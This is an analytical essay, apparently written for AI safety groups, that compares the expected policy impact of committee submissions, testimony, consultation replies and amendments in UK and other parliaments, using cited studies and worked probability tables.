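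An early version of the study covered 720 mass comment campaigns and 417 comments that companies and organisations wrote themselves. On average, the final rules matched 42% of the changes requested in the organisations' comments and 26% of those requested in campaigns, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Are Agencies Responsive To Mass Comment Campaigns?* (2019). This does not prove that either kind of comment caused the changes. But the average campaign message was only 223 words long, while one consumer group sent 16 pages of data and recommendations. A group with a few days to spare should therefore write one detailed comment before it organises thousands of short ones.

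Campaigns can succeed without visibly changing a rule. Brookings' *More than spam?* found that 57% of campaigns on EPA rules asked the agency to adopt its draft unchanged. Campaigns can also protect officials from political attack. In 2011 an EPA official told a hostile congressional committee that 800,000 comments supported a clean air rule. About two-thirds of those comments had come from campaigns.

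*Policy Influence*, a study of campaigns aimed at American agencies, found that coalitions did better when they mobilised more members of Congress. However, those members sided disproportionately with business-led coalitions rather than with the public interest groups that run most campaigns.

Policy historians see more influence from advocacy groups than researchers who study comments on rules do. According to the Sunlight Foundation's *Who has a say in Washington* (2014), historians often credit significant changes to advocacy groups rather than to businesses, even though there are far more business lobbyists. Both may be right, because historians study major new policies while researchers who study comments look at the details of rules already under way. Advocacy groups may be better at getting a subject onto the agenda than at winning the later argument over details. Historians may also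 remember successful movements more readily than failed ones.

One of the best British examples of a public campaign influencing policy is the Big Ask, which Friends of the Earth launched in 2005 to win a law on climate change. About 200,000 people wrote to their MPs, and 412 MPs signed a motion of support. Eighteen months after the launch, the government announced the bill that became the Climate Change Act 2008. But Friends of the Earth had well over 100 staff and more than 100 partner organisations, and the public already knew about climate change.

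lgonza estimates that more than 10,000 emails from British subscribers to ControlAI, a small AI safety group, brought in five to ten of its parliamentary supporters, or one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails. A campaign on this scale may be more useful for getting meetings than for persuading ministers directly.

### A worked example

Suppose a submission has a 10% chance of changing a committee's recommendation, the new recommendation has a one-third chance of success, and there is a 50% chance the government would have acted anyway. The submission's chance of making a difference is then 0.10 × 1/3 × 1/2, or about 1.7%. The one-third is the British success rate for larger changes, and the other two numbers are assumptions. The next table shows the effect of changing one input at a time.

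| Input | Pessimistic value | Result | Optimistic value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of changing a recommendation | 2% | 0.3% | 30% | 5% |
| Chance that the recommendation succeeds | 10% | 0.5% | 50% | 2.5% |
| Chance that the government would have acted anyway | 80% | 0.7% | 20% | 2.7% |
| All three together | | 0.04% | | 12% |

The highest result is 300 times the lowest, so the 1.7% is only a starting point. The first input is the least certain. The 21 inquiries that the LSE GV314 Group examined had 107 witnesses on average. If each witness had a 10% chance of changing a recommendation, about ten would do so in an average inquiry. A 10% chance seems high for ordinary submissions, many of which repeat each other, but reasonable for one with a specific proposal and new evidence.

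The table below compares inquiries with other routes by staff time. It assumes that a careful written submission takes five days, although a fifth of the submissions in the LSE GV314 Group's survey took less than half a day. It also assumes that half of all the changes would have happened anyway and that every change is equally valuable.

| Activity | Assumed staff days | Assumed chance of a change | Expected extra changes per 100 staff days |
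|---|---|---|---|
| Written submission | 5 | 3.3% | 0.33 |
| Submission and testimony | 10 | 10% | 0.50 |
| New consultation reply | 3 | 2% | 0.33 |
| Consultation reply adapted from a submission | 1 | 2% | 1.00 |
| Amendment with average success | 30 | 16% | 0.27 |
| Amendment with strong cross-party support | 30 | 33% | 0.55 |

On these assumptions, a group would need to write 60 submissions, taking 300 staff days, to expect one extra change in policy. A three-day consultation reply does better than a submission if it has more than a 2% chance of changing the government's decision. If the group can adapt a submission into a reply in a day, a chance above 0.7% is enough. It is therefore usually worth replying to a consultation on the same subject, even if the group expects little from it.

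An amendment that takes 30 days does better than a submission if its chance of success is above 20%. Cross-party strands succeeded at that rate in 2005–10 and at a much higher rate in 2010–12. But this assumes that the group can find members to propose the amendment. If it has only a 50% chance of finding them and spends the 30 days either way, the amendment needs a 40% chance of success once proposed, which is more than even the cross-party strands achieved.

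The figure for testimony assumes that appearing at a hearing triples the chance of changing a recommendation. This is roughly the gap in the survey between the effect claimed by people who gave both oral and written evidence and the effect claimed by those who gave only written evidence. Committees tend to invite people they already find useful, so the true effect of testifying is probably smaller. If testifying only doubled the chance, it would achieve no more per day than writing another submission.

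The table omits briefings because a signature is not a policy change. A group could add them by estimating how much one more supporter raises an amendment's chance of success, but ControlAI's results are not yet enough to estimate this. The value of a policy change can also matter more than all the other factors. For example, a 1% chance of a legal duty to report serious AI incidents may be worth more than a 10% chance of slightly clearer guidance.

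### Benefits and costs the calculation leaves out

Defenders of inquiries can argue that much of an inquiry's value comes from the contacts and public record it creates. The Australian charity Good Ancestors, for example, gained a senator's support through a hearing, even though the committee did not adopt its main proposal. A published submission can also be useful years later. Russell and Gover counted more than 1,700 mentions of select committees in debates on their 12 bills, an average of over 140 per bill. A peer who wants to amend a future AI bill can quote a group's evidence, and the group can send the same document to journalists and officials.

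These benefits can offset some of the time spent on a submission. If a submission takes five days but saves three days of searching for contacts later, it takes a net two days. The benefits are largest for newcomers, because an organisation that already knows the clerk, the chair and the minister's advisers gains fewer contacts from its tenth submission.

The opposing argument is that inquiries take up effort while ministers make decisions elsewhere. lgonza counted at least 530 AI-related meetings between British ministers and the AI industry or its allies from late 2024 to the end of 2025. The technology department held 314 of them, and it met industry almost nine times as often as everyone else. ControlAI had about one ministerial meeting. Meetings give companies many chances to comment on a policy before a committee hears of it, though they do not prove influence.

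The strength of this argument depends on what a group would do instead. A small charity that skips an inquiry won't automatically get a meeting with a minister, and it may need to take part in the inquiry to become known. A larger group that can get meetings has more to lose by spending weeks on submissions, especially when ministers make the main decision before the committee reports, as happened with Australia's social media ban.

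### Advice for AI safety groups

Submitting evidence to an inquiry is worthwhile when ministers have not settled their position and the group has new findings or a specific proposal. It is also worthwhile if the inquiry might recommend something harmful that nobody else is likely to oppose. A submission should take about a week at most, unless the group can reuse the work. Scrutiny of a draft bill deserves more time than a general inquiry because the government has already decided to legislate.

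**Seeking an invitation to testify** makes sense when the group has someone who knows the evidence first-hand and can explain it simply. It is most valuable when the committee will question AI companies or ministers afterwards, because members can then put the group's points to them. In the LSE GV314 Group's survey of witnesses, 87% agreed that they had been able to get their points across, though 54% found the session at least somewhat intimidating. A group with only general warnings to offer would do better to suggest a witness with first-hand knowledge.

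Helping to start an inquiry makes sense for a group when no bill or consultation is open, the government has no firm position, and the group already knows members who care about the subject. ControlAI says its work led to hearings on AI risk and superintelligence in the Canadian Parliament. *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026) lists two people from ControlAI among the witnesses, along with several others who worry about extreme risks from AI. This is ControlAI's own account, and the hearings might have happened anyway, but it suggests that briefings can influence an inquiry's subject and choice of witnesses. If a suitable bill is already in parliament, an amendment is usually quicker.

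**Following up after the report** is the best-supported advice, because 34 of the 47 strands that Russell and colleagues traced to committees also involved pressure from other members. A group that spends five days on a submission should reserve at least five more for the months after the report. If the committee has adopted something close to its proposal, the group can draft an amendment and look for supporters in several parties. For example, a group could use the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to pursue the Commons business committee's concern about the reporting of AI incidents. A group that has given no evidence can also follow up, and may get more from ten days of this than from two submissions.

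A group should usually skip an inquiry if ministers have already announced their decision, the subject is far from its expertise, or other organisations are making the same points. It can still show support by signing a joint submission, which takes an hour. Skipping also makes sense when a consultation or a bill on the same subject has a deadline in the same week and the group has time for only one. The group can send the committee a short note later, when members are preparing to question the minister.
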